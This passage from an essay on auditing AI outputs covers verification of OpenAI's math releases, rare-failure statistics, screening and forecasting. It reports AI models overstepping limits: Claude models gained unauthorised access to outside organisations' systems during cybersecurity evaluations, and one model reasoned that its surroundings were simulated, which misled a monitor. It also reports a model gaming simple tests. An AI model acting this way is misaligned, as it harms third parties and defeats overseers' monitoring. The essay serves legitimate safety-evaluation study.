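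Bowkis and colleagues consider this a central problem for safety assessments. AI agents with the same training may share errors, and so may the people who review their work. Separate papers may also use the same methods. Papers can be dependent as a group even if every pair of them is independent. Debate and similar methods usually treat a claim as a chain of deductions, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that these methods have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain conclusions that depend on each other.

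One response is to ask an agent to select a few important papers, which simplifies the combination but shifts the difficulty to judging the agent's selection. Another is to map the dependencies, as some safety engineers do with networks of conditional probabilities. That takes expert time, and the map can only include dependencies somebody has thought of.

### Separating calculation from judgement

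Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, built a system for social science research that separates the parts a computer can do reliably from the parts that need judgement. An AI model suggests questions and interprets results, while fixed code prepares the data and runs the statistics. People review the research question, the method for inferring cause and effect, and the decision to publish, and can stop the work at each of these points.

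Experts found critical failures in 16% of 100 runs of this system, compared with 72% of 100 runs of a version where the same model also wrote the code and nobody could stop it. Some of the improvement may come from producing fewer bad outputs rather than from catching them, so it does not measure J.

The part that needed the most judgement remained the weakest. Even in the controlled version, 35% of runs lacked a credible method for inferring cause and effect. Only 16% had a critical failure, so some runs without one were still unsound. Zhu and colleagues tested a system they had built, and independent tests might give different results.

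### Requiring outputs that a machine can check

An auditor can require a different kind of output instead of improving the judge. In mathematics, an AI system can write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. Mathematicians then don't have to search a 100-page proof for errors they might miss. Software can also list any gaps in the proof and any extra assumptions it relies on.

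Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the written paper claims, which is usually much quicker than checking the proof but not trivial. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

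Formalising and verifying a proof can take much less computing than finding it. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

For software, the usual equivalent is a set of tests, which guarantees less because tests cover only some inputs. Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to pass simple tests without getting better at the task. An auditor therefore needs tests that the system could not predict, and enough of them to cover unusual cases. For many other outputs, such as advice, policy analysis or a judgement about whether a model is safe, nobody knows how to write a complete formal check.

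### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI warned that some results without a formal proof could contain errors.

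The manuscripts are public, so anyone can pick one at random and review it. If 5% contained a serious error, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one of them, but reviewers would have difficulty recognising it. Reviewers had already met this difficulty in February with First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems for AI systems. Scientific American reported that experts would need days to vet the submissions, and that some solutions that seemed credible at first soon came into question. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

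About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). In a smaller release on 1 August, all ten results had formal proofs, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

Less than a day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, correcting proofs, hypotheses and statements of results. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the error behind the withdrawals, while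 Infobae credits outside experts.

The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the manuscripts, but this is not an estimate of the error rate, because nobody has reported that the errors came from a random sample, and we don't know what share of errors the people who looked would catch. The wrong sign affected three manuscripts, which shows that errors can be correlated.

The question was still open in late November, according to Infobae. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs. Another mathematician said a colleague could not understand a manuscript about one of his favourite problems. A reviewer who cannot understand a manuscript cannot give an informative verdict on it, even if the manuscript is easy to obtain.

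In an audit, mathematicians would only need to compare the formal and written statements of results that have Lean proofs. If each of the 372 groups has one main result, about 216 of those results have no Lean proof. Reviewing a random 50 of these at three days each would take 150 expert days. If the experts found no serious errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would be about 6%, assuming they would have recognised any that were there. Asking OpenAI to formalise more results could be cheaper, and the rest of the audit would depend less on experts recognising every serious error.

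### Holding outputs back

If nobody can judge a kind of output and no machine can check it, the only options left are to withhold it or pass it to someone better able to judge it. OpenAI did this with some later results. In October it claimed a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but kept the 1,147-page proof private. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

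OpenAI also claimed to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held belief about how quickly computers can solve certain logical puzzles. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists will examine the proof, including two who helped develop the hypothesis. One of them is Russell Impagliazzo, who proved the original hardcore lemma. At the specialists' request, OpenAI immediately published the text and a Lean version so other researchers can check the proof too.

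This kind of review is expensive, and withholding outputs delays the benefits of the correct ones. An auditor can limit both the expense and the delay by withholding only the kinds of output that the overseer judged at near chance when tested on outputs with known errors. For the overseer who is reliable on four fifths of outputs and guesses on the rest, this means withholding one output in five.

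Asking an AI judge how confident it is may not reveal which outputs it can't judge. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for getting truthful answers from a model when people can't supply reliable labels. The tests mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political opinions that have no agreed answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the opinions, but many were at least as confident about the opinions. The study used older Llama models and some artificial tests, so newer judges may do better, but an auditor would need to check this before relying on a judge to recognise its own limits.

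If a system loses reward for flagged outputs but not for outputs withheld because nobody can judge them, training may favour unjudgeable outputs. Developers would reduce this incentive by giving no reward for withheld outputs, although the system might then learn to make unjudgeable outputs look like ones the overseer can judge.

### Reporting what nobody judged

When none of these remedies is practical, the auditor should report that some of the sample was not judged. Similarly, when financial auditors cannot get enough evidence about an important part of a company's accounts, they qualify their opinion or decline to give one.

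Suppose an auditor samples 1,000 outputs and the overseer can judge 800 of them. After correcting for the overseer's errors, the auditor estimates that 2% of outputs of those kinds are bad. The other 200 are of kinds that the overseer judges no better than chance. They might all be good or all be bad, so the overall rate is somewhere between 1.6% and 21.6%, before allowing for sampling error. Sampling 100,000 outputs would make the 2% estimate more precise, but the range would still be 20 percentage points wide.

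The auditor could narrow the gap by sending some of the unjudged outputs to experts. If the experts examined a random 50 and found five bad ones, the estimate for that group would be 10%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 22%. The overall estimate would be 3.6%, with a range of roughly 2.3% to 6% if the 2% figure were exact. At one day per output, the review would take 50 expert days.

Without the experts, the report should give the 2% estimate for the outputs the overseer could judge, describe the kinds she could not, and state that these make up a fifth of the sample. It should also give the evidence for where the line between the two groups falls. If the company's release limit is 5%, counting every unjudged output as good would give an overall rate of 1.6%, and the system would appear to pass even though the audit has not established whether it meets the limit.

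## Audit design when failures are too rare to be sampled

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades before AI auditors did. The best-known target, for civil airliners, is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. This target is reasonable because even a system that meets it has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, concluded that testing alone could not show that a program met such a target.

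### What failure-free testing can show

Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. If it fails at a constant but unknown rate, and the observer has no prior opinion about that rate, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To expect an even chance of it lasting another billion hours, an observer must first see it run for a billion hours without failing, which takes about 114,000 years. Much the same formula applies to a spot-check. If an overseer who never misses a failure has read 1,000 clean answers, the chance that the next million are all clean is about one in a thousand.

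Strong prior beliefs shorten the test, but most of the confidence in the result then comes from those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer wants a median time to failure of a million hours but is prepared to test for only 1,000. The engineer essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test starts.

Even with many copies running at once, a very rare failure can still take too long to observe. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would take about 10¹⁰ hours to fail for the first time, and 10,000 copies would still take 114 years. They thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

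Copies of an AI model are cheap, so a developer may be able to run a billion test inputs, but a person or another system has to judge the outputs. By the 3/(ps) rule, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ requires 3 billion reviews even from a perfect overseer, which would take 300 million hours at six minutes per review. At that failure rate, a model that answers a billion questions a day would fail about once a day.

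Fixing each fault as it appears also has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system debugged this way. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Testing tends to find frequent faults first, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to appear.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in a million executions and runs once a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that the chance of system failure in an hour is about 10⁻⁸ if the versions fail independently, but could be as high as 1% if they do not. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as before. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others for every version, so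 even separately written programs tend to fail together.

A better judge would not shorten any of these tests, because they already assume that someone notices every failure. The auditor has to change which outputs the overseer examines.

### Drawing more from high-risk groups

Stratified sampling divides the inputs into groups and lets the auditor sample the dangerous groups more heavily. If group k makes up a share w_k of ordinary use and fails at a rate p_k, the overall rate is

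p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

The auditor estimates each p_k separately and then weights it by the group's share, which removes the effect of the uneven sampling.

Suppose the assistant still gives the dangerous answer once in a million inputs, and nine tenths of the failures come from questions about chemicals, which make up 0.1% of inputs. The failure rate on those questions is about nine in 10,000. If the auditor reviews 9,000 answers to those questions and 1,000 other answers, the sample will contain about eight failures. A random sample of 10,000 would contain 0.01 on average.

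The auditor now has a good estimate for chemical questions, but not for the assistant as a whole. The 1,000 clean answers from the other group are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3% in that group, which makes up 99.9% of use. If the auditor had drawn all 10,000 answers at random and found no failures, the upper limit on p would have been ten times lower. If the 9,000 chemical answers had also been clean, they would have shown only that chemical questions add at most about 3 × 10⁻⁷ to p.

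The gain in precision therefore depends on the share of failures that occur outside the high-risk group. If every failure involved chemicals, sampling only those questions would reduce the variance of the estimate of p a thousandfold. If a tenth of the failures occurred elsewhere, even the best division of the 10,000 reviews would reduce it only about eightfold.

### Searching for failures

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model fail and learn from each attempt. A successful attempt gives developers a failure they can fix, which random sampling may never do. But it doesn't show how often the failure would occur in use, because the red-teamers chose inputs to make the model fail.

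*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that a search can find failures so rare that no user would ever meet them, and can miss more common ones by trying the wrong kind of input or settling on a poor solution. An unsuccessful search is therefore evidence of safety only to the extent that the search method is good at finding failures. An auditor could test this by training known triggers into copies of the model and counting how many the search finds, although real triggers may be harder to find than planted ones.

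Some methods both search for failures and estimate their rate. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of multilevel splitting to prompts instead of activations. Its method, RareTrap, turns lists of random numbers into prompts using a second language model's vocabulary. The levels are thresholds for how extreme the tested model's response is.

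Eshra and colleagues tested RareTrap on ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in some cases needed only 200 responses. The target behaviours were extremely long answers and, for the open-weight models, endless repetition. The rates apply to prompts made of words generated from random numbers, which are unlike most real questions, and they change when a different model supplies the vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues warn against treating them as rates in actual use. The rates are more useful for comparing models on the same set of prompts.

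### Screening every output

A developer can also run an automatic screen that takes little compute on every output and have the overseer review only what it flags. Suppose the assistant gives ten million answers, ten of which are dangerous. A screen that catches 80% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless ones would flag eight of the ten, along with about 1,000 harmless answers. The overseer would read only about 1,008 answers, and dangerous answers would be about 8,000 times as common among them as in the full set.

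The other two dangerous answers never reach her, however good she is. The overall catch rate is therefore the screen's catch rate, s₁, times her own, s₂. If she finds no dangerous answers among those flagged from N outputs, the upper limit on p is 3/(N·s₁·s₂). For ten million outputs and a perfect overseer, that is about 4 × 10⁻⁷ with this screen, but 3 × 10⁻⁵ with one that catches only one dangerous answer in 100. The audit gives no upper limit on the rate of any kind of failure that the screen cannot recognise.

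Reading a sample of the unflagged answers is a poor way to measure s₁, because the auditor would be looking for two dangerous answers among ten million. The auditor has to estimate s₁ from planted examples instead, despite all their weaknesses. Screening thus replaces the sampling problem with a judgment problem, and an inexpensive program now makes the judgments.

The overseer may also become less careful, because more than 99% of the flagged answers are harmless. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people lose the ability to oversee a system effectively when it seldom needs their intervention.

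### Anthropic's search of its evaluation runs

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. After OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on 23 July and by the next day had identified all three incidents, which involved six runs. The earliest incident dated to April. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

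Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of including any of the six, and a sample would have needed about 55,000 runs to have a 95% chance. Searching the whole set was the better design. But the records had existed for up to three months, and Anthropic acknowledges that it and its evaluation partner could have reviewed them more thoroughly.

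The search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, so the problem was older than the July report had indicated. In a follow-up that Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September, Anthropic said it had relied on an AI agent to search the records quickly, and that the agent had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts, which contained the fourth incident, in August while collecting material for METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation.

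Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four is encouraging but compatible with a catch rate as low as 47%. Anthropic also designed the search after it knew what the incidents looked like. A serious failure that left no sign of internet access would not have reached the second stage. The total excludes an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of a Claude model.

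A screen can miss the output that matters most. Anthropic also tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, would have caught the three incidents it announced in July. They would have missed the one that worried Anthropic most. The model had argued in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

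### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure rate of one in a million can mean that one input in a million always triggers the failure, or that every input triggers it once in a million attempts, since a language model's output is usually partly random. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a particular input produces the failure its elicitation probability. The base rate p is the average elicitation probability over all inputs. An auditor who asks the same question repeatedly may find a rare output to that question, but will miss failures that only untried inputs trigger.

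The Anthropic incidents depended mainly on a rare input, an evaluation mistakenly connected to the internet. When Anthropic simulated one incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Chance also played a part. One of the other models had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the record of that run, it usually continued the attack.

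In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied rare outputs by asking five small models 313 harmful questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave its most likely answer to each. After 10,000 random answers per question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

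An AI judge decided which answers were harmful, so some of this increase may be false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, on average, would flag at least one in a sample of 10,000 63% of the time. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge's false-alarm rate was at most about one in 50,000 on that model's answers, but it could have been higher on Llama's.

Since 10,000 answers per question is expensive, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling with a deliberately less safe version of the model. They construct it as follows:

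1. They record the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples and calculate the average difference between the two.
2. They add this difference to the activations while the model writes, which makes harmful answers more likely.
3. They keep the altered model close to the original, by blending the two models' word choices or by switching back to the original after the first few words.
4. They choose the strength of these adjustments on a tenth of the questions.

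They then sample answers from the altered model and reweight the harmful ones to estimate the original model's rate.

The method matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary answers would have a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer. It requires access to the model's internals and a judge that can recognise the harm.

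If the altered model produces nothing harmful, the question may be safe, or the alteration may fail to bring out the kind of harm the original model occasionally produces. The smallest estimates, some as low as 10⁻¹², are also hard to check, because 10,000 ordinary answers can't confirm rates far below 10⁻⁴ and the comparison left out questions for which ordinary sampling had found no harm.

### Forecasting from a sample to deployment

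Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to predict how a model will behave on far more questions than anyone has tested. A test may produce no harmful answer at all, yet some questions will have come closer than others. The method estimates how quickly the worst elicitation probability rises as the number of questions grows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability e of each test question.
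2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln e), which rises with e.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, calculate S(ψ), the share of questions that score higher, and fit the straight line ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to the point where S is 1/n, and convert that score back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n questions.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is approximately straight.

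In practice, −ln e shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions rises tenfold. Suppose one test question in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast assumes that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of questions | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
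|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | Forecast |

For the main experiment, an AI model wrote 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these questions and compared the forecasts with the actual worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than the probability of any harmful answer.

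The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% when the researchers used 900 questions to forecast results for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores was less accurate, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the researchers' method.

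A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku resembled real misuse more closely. It sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst elicitation probability would exceed one half.

Small probabilities add up across many questions, so the combined risk matters as well as the risk from the worst question. If 100,000 users each ask a question with an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk for up to 500,000 questions. Their forecasts from 1,000 test questions were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

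Their longest forecasts covered a few hundred to a few thousand times as many questions as the tests. Going from 1,000 test questions to a billion in use would be a millionfold increase. They expect the method to work at that scale but could not check. Angell and colleagues also made accurate forecasts for the worst question, using their own estimates of elicitation probabilities, but for only about twice as many questions as they had tested.

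A reassuring forecast means that the risk appears to rise slowly among questions like those in the test. It is weak evidence against a sudden trigger, such as one particular phrase that makes an otherwise well-behaved model fail. Test questions without that phrase may all have elicitation probabilities close to zero, and the ten highest can't be used to predict how the model will respond to the phrase.

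### When the inputs change

All these designs measure the failure rate on a particular distribution of inputs, and that distribution can change while the model stays the same. Suppose a phrase appears in one input in 100 million, and the model fails on half of the inputs that contain it. The failure rate is 5 × 10⁻⁹, and a system that receives ten million inputs a day fails about once every 20 days. Then the phrase spreads on social media until one input in 1,000 contains it. The failure rate is now 5 × 10⁻⁴, and the system fails about 5,000 times a day.

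If no input becomes more than R times as common after release as it was before, the failure rate can rise at most R-fold. After n clean reviews by a perfect overseer, the upper limit on the new rate is 3R/n. In the example, R is 100,000, so a limit of one in 10,000 would have required 3 billion clean reviews before release. R is usually unknown in advance, and it has no upper limit if an input did not exist during the test.

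Littlewood and Strigini gave a similar warning about ordinary software. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. A language model's reliability depends even on how a question is worded. Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword nearly all of their harmful questions, 25 times each. The new versions generally kept the original meaning and were not written to trick the tested model into answering. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%.

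Jones and colleagues assume that test questions and later questions come from the same distribution. They suggest drawing test questions from past use or from a small trial release, but acknowledge that users may find new uses for a model and that attackers adapt to it.

In Anthropic's figures, the rate depends heavily on the inputs. The six runs found in July made up about four in 100,000 of the evaluation runs in that search. The seven runs in all four incidents made up about one in 70 million of the transcripts in the later search, which covered many other kinds of work. Neither rate can be used to predict how often such incidents would happen in ordinary use, where users rarely ask Claude to carry out a cyberattack and Anthropic's usual safeguards are active. Both rates would also change if another partner connected its evaluations to the internet by mistake.

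Audit results are easier to apply to a new mix of inputs when the auditor reports each group's failure rate separately from how common the group is. If questions about chemicals become ten times as common, the auditor can recalculate p without a new test, provided the questions within the group have not changed. The developer can track each group's share during use and order a new audit when a dangerous group grows. Jones and colleagues also propose tracking the highest elicitation probability among live questions, since it may start to rise before the first harmful answer appears.
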